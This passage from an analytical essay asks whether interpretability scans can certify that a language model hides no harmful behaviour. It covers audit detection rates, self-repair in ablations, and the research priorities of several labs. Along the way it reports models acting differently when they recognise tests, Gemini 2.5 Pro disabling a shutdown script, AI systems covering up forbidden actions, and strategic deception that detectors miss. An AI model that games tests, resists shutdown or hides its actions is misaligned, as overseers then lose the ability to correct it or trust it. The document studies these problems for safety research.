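This shows that the description captured something the model used. The result is fragile because the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and apparently did not occur in the public version of the model. A similar edit, from "rabbit" to "mouse" in the plan for a rhyme, worked about half the time. Both tests relied on the reconstructor, which was trained with the verbaliser. An intervention that used neither would be stronger evidence.

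The person or program that designs the interventions should also be independent of the tool that wrote the account. Khan and colleagues' agents sometimes tested only the easy part of a hypothesis. In Barez's medical example, the system would change a model's weights until the investigator no longer reported that hair colour affected a decision, then use the same investigator to check whether the repair had worked. A separate program could choose the tests, record the account's predictions before running them, and compare those predictions with ones made without the account.

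Such tests can be cheap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues spent $1 to $2 on a full investigation of one behaviour, so 300 investigations would cost a few hundred dollars. If all 300 of an account's predictions were correct, its error rate on similar tests would probably be below 1%.

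## Whether a full scan could show that nothing harmful is hidden

Even an account that got all 300 predictions right would not rule out hidden harmful behavior, because a sample of that size would almost certainly miss a response to one rare phrase. Supporters of a whole-network scan hope that a complete reading will fill this gap. They reason that if a tool has read every part of the network and found nothing harmful, the network contains nothing harmful. That inference and most of the safety case for reading everything depend on premise 5, that whatever the account leaves out is small and harmless.

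### From "nothing found" to "nothing there"

Suppose that a coding assistant writes secure programs except when a file names a certain bank. It then leaves a hole that an attacker could use. A scan of the assistant reports nothing harmful. There are five ways this could happen:

- The scan never reached the part that recognises the bank.
- It reached the part, but no text in the scan mentioned the bank, so the part stayed inactive.
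- The part was active, but the automated reader gave it the wrong label, such as "words in capitals".
- The reader correctly labelled one part "this bank" and another "skips a security check", but nobody noticed that the first activates the second. This is Nanda's worry about combinations.
- The part stayed unexplained, and the researchers assumed that the few unexplained parts didn't matter.

A single one of these failures is enough to make the report wrong. A clean result is still evidence, though, and its strength depends on how often the scan finds problems that exist. If *p* is the probability of a hidden problem before the scan, and *d* is the chance that the scan would find it, the probability after a clean result is

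*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*),

assuming that the scan never raises a false alarm. For someone who starts with a 10% suspicion, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the scan finds an existing problem | Probability of a hidden problem after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

The first row matches the highest rate at which agents found the hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, so a clean result from such an audit is very weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive.

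Developers can estimate *d* by planting problems in models and counting how many the scan finds. To be 95% confident that the scan finds at least 99% of such problems, they would have to plant about 300 and the scan would have to find them all. A large company could do that. But people can only plant the kinds of problem they have thought of, and the ones that training produces may look different. An auditor who knows there is something to find will also search harder than one who expects a clean result.

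Inputs are a separate difficulty because, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, developers can't put a model in every possible environment. They rely instead on tests and on observing the model in limited settings, but behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in real use. OpenAI found that models prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although one would expect them to behave better when they know that someone is testing them. The tests were still informative, since models that did better in them tended to do better in real use.

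Labels also depend on the inputs used to find them. AI Frontiers describes a 2021 study of a single neuron in BERT, in which the sentences that activated the neuron most strongly shared a convincing pattern. In a different collection of text, the pattern disappeared, and the neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentence. After Goodfire's neuron papers came out, testingthewaters (2026) recalled in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that one original purpose of interpretability was to predict harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, including in situations unlike the training data. Labels checked only on ordinary text are least reliable in those situations.

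The unexplained remainder could also contain more computation than its small percentage suggests. The 66,000 or more neuron poles in Qwen3-32B that Cammarata doesn't yet understand belong to at least 33,000 neurons. That is enough neurons for about 2,000 networks the size of the 16-neuron network that ARC's researchers have not fully explained. Olah once warned that a large part of what networks do may be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to *The Beauty of Something Grown*. In theory, a network can contain behaviour that no feasible inspection would find.

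### Parts that take over from each other

Even if a network behaves exactly as before after researchers ablate all its unexplained parts, those parts may not be harmless. Other parts may have taken over through self-repair, as the backup heads do in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John.

For example, suppose part A adds 3 to the score of the right answer. A later part, B, reads A's output and adds ReLU(2 − A), so it contributes only when that output is below 2.

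| Ablated | A adds | B adds | Score | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 | – |
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the normal run, A supplies the entire score, but removing A lowers the score by only a third. Removing B alone doesn't change it. Researchers who ignored every part whose removal lowered the score by less than 2 would dismiss both, although removing both together reduces the score to zero. A record of activations would not help much, because B is inactive on this text until someone removes A.

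Two other effects look similar from outside. The first involves negative heads. Suppose a later head subtracts half of whatever A adds, so the score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. Removing A also removes the subtraction, so the score drops by 1.5 instead of 3. The second effect occurs because transformers rescale each vector before every stage. If two parts contribute 3 and 4 along perpendicular directions, rescaling the vector to length one gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the first part, it gives (0, 1), so the second part's signal grows by a quarter even though that part still contributes 4.

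Networks can tolerate much larger losses than this. According to AI Frontiers, models often keep most of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers.

Self-repair mainly undermines ablation experiments that leave the behaviour unchanged. The ablated part may have been inactive or duplicated, or another part may have taken over. A change in behaviour is easier to interpret, since it probably means the part matters, unless the replacement value caused the damage. But a claim that nothing harmful is hidden depends mostly on ablations that change nothing. Self-repair also means that a developer who removes a harmful part and sees the harm stop in tests can't be sure that a backup won't bring it back on other texts.

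Researchers can partly get around this by holding later parts at their original activations during an ablation. With B held at 0, removing A lowers the score by the full 3. But holding parts fixed also blocks any real effect A has through them, and it puts the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Reading the weights can also help, since the negative connection from A to B is there whether or not B is active.

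Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists self-repair among the reasons near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far from achievable. Others include superposition, the errors that remain in feature dictionaries, and the long, branching work that models now do with tools and over many turns of conversation. Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying despite these obstacles.

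### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao thinks researchers should look inside models. His first argument is that some explanations are very hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A model that passes every test may share its developers' aims, or it may be scheming, which means hiding different aims until it can act on them. Gao compares studying such a model from outside to finding a fault in a program by adding lines that print values. The programmer runs the program repeatedly, learns a little each time, and can easily form a misleading picture. A debugger, which pauses the program and shows what is in its memory, often reveals at once that the programmer had made several false assumptions.

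The comparison makes interpretability look a little easier than it is, because programmers name the variables that a debugger shows. It also shows a limit of full understanding, since programmers overlook security holes in their own software for years despite having the complete source code.

Gao's second argument is that future models may be very different from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety method works won't know when it is about to fail. Understanding the method might give them some warning. He likens developers without that understanding to someone who fixes broken software by switching settings that sound relevant until it runs again. He thinks many of the methods that pragmatic researchers use will certainly break at some point, and that these researchers are hoping the methods last long enough.

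Gao also argues that researchers can get feedback while pursuing such a distant goal, since they can measure progress on weaker tests and then move to stricter ones. The 26 attention heads in the circuit for the sentence about Mary and John have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. In OpenAI's sparse models, circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao accepts that this isn't a direct comparison, but expects researchers can extend the techniques to existing models.

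Gao hopes this work could lead to a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. Patterns that recur in it might make it easier to build a readable GPT-2. A readable GPT-2 would still be a very long way from a readable version of a current model, and Gao says full understanding might not be possible. He thinks the potential benefit is large enough to justify trying.

This case is a better argument for research than for premise 5. Researchers would learn a lot about models in general from knowing how one readable model works, but that would not show that a different, unreadable model contains nothing harmful.

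### Google DeepMind's case for partial knowledge

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which Nanda leads, begins its argument with a misleading test result. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them.

Researchers led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic found a direction in a model's activations that represented being tested. The company later did much the same for Claude Mythos Preview, but Lindsey's team used only one pair of prompts. When they subtracted the direction, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. More elaborate methods, including sparse autoencoders, did no better. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the field's long effort towards near-complete understanding had been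 useless for this.

The subtraction showed that the 0% was false, but it only partly solved the problem, so the 8% is not the true rate either. Google DeepMind also points out that it is hard to check whether a change in behaviour comes from lower awareness of the test or from a side effect of the intervention.

The team now expects each project to have a goal that matters for safety, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task" on a current model that measures progress toward that goal. It adopted this rule after spending much of 2024 improving the reconstruction scores of sparse autoencoders without learning whether the autoencoders were useful. Researchers may explore freely, but the team aims to check after two weeks whether they have found anything that holds up on a proxy task.

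*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes researchers trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Someone who found the mechanism for this behaviour in a scan might have taken it as proof of a dangerous drive for self-preservation. The researchers instead read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction to follow. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

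The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives within two to five years. It still hopes to understand models better, but it wants to judge every method, including ambitious reverse-engineering, by what it achieves on tasks.

Nanda describes fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception as a narrow aim. In a podcast passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says he sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees some people want. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, says Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

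Proxy tasks can give false reassurance too. The team's example is a lie detector that works only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. It would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception completely. Trusting that test result would be the same mistake as concluding from a clean scan that a model hides nothing harmful. The only special protection pragmatic research offers against this mistake is the team's advice to keep looking for ways a task might differ from the real goal.

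A commenter on the post objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution before they existed, and that demanding results within ten years may drive people away from the most important science. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it the field should do. They expect researchers to do plenty of it anyway, because many enjoy it most.

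### A short account of a very large model

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott go further and doubt that the kind of explanation researchers want exists. In their 2025 essay for AI Frontiers, they argue that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough for a person to grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. If a paragraph could capture everything the model does, they argue, someone could probably build a vastly smaller model that did the same. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

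They also argue that shortening an explanation loses the exceptions, which are often where the risks lie. The description "it reports the largest number" leaves out the inputs on which those small networks fail, and these would matter most in a safety audit. In a larger example from 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, that seemed to handle one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those parts performed worse, so other parts must have been involved.

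A searchable account of a network could be much longer than a paragraph, which weakens the argument about length as an objection to a whole-network scan. A 20-word description of each of Qwen3-32B's 3.28 million poles would come to about 66 million words, or roughly 400 megabytes, and would take a person more than two years to read full-time. But even this would be less than 1% of the size of the weights, so it could be complete only if nearly everything in the weights were redundant or made no difference to behaviour. Some of what the weights contain is certainly redundant, since the neurons in a layer could swap places, along with their weights, without changing the output. Nobody knows how much of the rest consists of exceptions that no short description would cover.

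Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems without tracing every molecule. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthen or suppress them. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 fits this advice, since it used a single direction and no knowledge of circuits. But with this approach, as with a probe, researchers find only what they look for, so they can't establish that nothing else is there.

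The claim that interpretability had produced almost no returns in more than a decade now looks too harsh, because the neuron descriptions of 2026 did well in tests. But they still capture a neuron's usual behavior much better than the exceptions to it.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of its own on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how these work together. This aim is very close to what premises 2 to 4 require. Over the past year, the team has moved towards research that it expects to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of abstraction.

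The team's current work includes detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team also continues some basic research on how models think and how training generalises.

One reason for the change is that developers may soon be less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that tools for monitoring activations directly have become more urgent. These changes in the models also weaken one part of Google DeepMind's case. Reading the written reasoning was enough to explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown, but the same method may fail on a model that writes out less of its reasoning.

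Another reason is to investigate real incidents, since Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. To explain such an incident to the public, a company needs to know what the model was responding to when it acted, and activations can provide evidence of that. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour, because alignment training often generalises poorly.

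These reasons are about urgency, and someone could accept all of them and still believe that researchers will one day understand a network fully. The change is in some tension with Amodei's hope for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems by 2027. But detecting most problems doesn't require complete knowledge of a network, and the new priorities may bring that goal closer than the old ones would have.

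### Impossible, or worth less for now

People often confuse the claim that complete knowledge of a large network is impossible with the claim that partial knowledge is worth more at present. Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to making the first claim, but they say only that complete knowledge is probably intractable, and they don't want all such research to stop. Google DeepMind's team makes the second claim. It says it can't rule out success with more time, and calls ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several. Gao rejects the second claim, at least for the field as a whole, and leaves the first open.

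The claims are also independent. Someone who expects a full account of a large model by 2045 could still work on monitoring today because dangerous models may arrive sooner, and someone who thinks a full account is impossible could still attempt one because the attempt might produce better tools. Each claim also needs different evidence. A complete explanation of even a modest language model would be strong evidence against the first. To test the second, researchers could give one group the best partial tools and another the most complete available account of the same model, then compare how many planted problems each group finds with the same effort.

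They agree more about the current situation. None of them thinks today's tools can certify a large model as free of hidden harm, and Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Gao all see value in both kinds of research.

Several partial methods may be more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model than one method that covers every part. If the developer starts with a 10% estimate that the model has a hidden problem, and three methods each have a 50% chance of finding it, a clean result from all three lowers the estimate to about 1.4%, provided they miss problems independently. If they all miss the same problems, the estimate falls only to 5.3%, the same as with one method. Three tools that label neurons from the same ordinary text will probably share many blind spots. Reading the weights, monitoring activations in real use and testing behaviour should share fewer, though all three could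 still miss a response to one rare phrase.
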